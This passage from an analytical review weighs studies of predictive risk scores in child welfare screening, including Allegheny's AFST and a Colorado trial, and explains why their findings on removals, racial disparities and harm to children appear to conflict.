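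Baron explains in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that this model also predicts removal within two years. A prediction of removal therefore led to more removals, the feedback that the AFST's developers had tried to avoid. The extra removals may be good for the children, but they are not evidence that the prediction was right.

Baron takes the fall in later reports as a sign that children were safer. Later reports are more independent evidence than placement. But a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents who had been reported, so the extra placements could automatically account for some of the fall. Hospital records would help show whether the children who stayed at home were safer too.

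In a county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this natural experiment to compare the two, with about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When workers had scores, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the rest to a less intrusive track. Their handling of high-risk reports did not change in this way, and the effects faded over time.

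The county did not randomly assign reports to mornings and afternoons, so the two sets may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The measures of success are also limited. The score brought workers' choice of track closer to the model's predictions, which is an improvement only if the model is right. Fewer investigations of low-risk families would be good if those children were safe.

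Haim and Vaithianathan also describe mixed results from places that use scores after an investigation has begun. In one state, investigations of poorer families rose in some counties while disparities fell in others. A study of 121 counties found smaller racial gaps but no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments, and possibly more intervention in poor families.

### Disagreements over facts and over outcomes

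The child-welfare studies differ as much in what they count as success as in what they found:

| Study | Comparison | Main outcomes | Who determines them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Before and after | Further action, new reports | The agency; people who report |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after, by race | Investigations, removals | The agency; courts |
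| *Better Together?* | Lottery by family | Hospital visits, investigations | Doctors and families; the agency |
| Baron and colleagues | Lottery | Placements, services, new reports | The agency; courts; people who report |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Mornings and afternoons | Investigations, type of response | The agency |

Some of the conflict with earlier research is over facts. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found almost the same racial gap in Allegheny's investigations before and after the AFST was introduced, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap shrank by nearly a third. The first team counted individual children and used data only up to May 2018. The second counted reports, covered a longer period both before and after the change, and left out families with an open case. These choices could explain the different results, which someone with the county's data could check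 by running both analyses on the same reports. Allegheny County DHS says the county makes more than 80 screening decisions a day, so the answer affects many families.

Other findings only seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues concluded that workers reduce the disparities in the algorithm's scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues concluded that the algorithm reduces the disparities in workers' decisions. Both can be true if workers with a score produce a smaller gap than either the score alone or workers without it. The Colorado estimates fit this pattern for Black children, though they are imprecise. For Hispanic and low-income children, the score alone would have produced significantly larger gaps than workers without it.

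The impact evaluations compared the AFST with having no tool, while the ACLU's audit compared it with a version that left out juvenile probation and other permanent marks. A county could accept that the AFST improved on its old practice and still remove those records, especially since they barely affect the model's accuracy.

The interviews can be reconciled with the trial. Allegheny's screeners said that a forecast of removal was often irrelevant to judging whether a child was safe today. Colorado's workers seem to have agreed, since they did not investigate more high-scoring children, and harm still fell. But the Colorado results may not apply to Allegheny. Colorado's workers decided in groups, and nobody penalized them for not using the tool, while some of Allegheny's screeners made their recommendations alone and felt pressure to agree with high scores.

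The remaining disagreement is about which outcomes matter. The parents in the workshops by Stapleton, Lee and colleagues feared that agencies would investigate them for having once asked for help. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, but the outcomes in the table include how many families the agencies investigated but not how the visits affected those whose children were safe. A score that prevented some injuries by sending investigators to many such families would look like a success in hospital records. Deciding whether it was a success would require evidence from those families and a judgement about how much distress to accept for each injury prevented.
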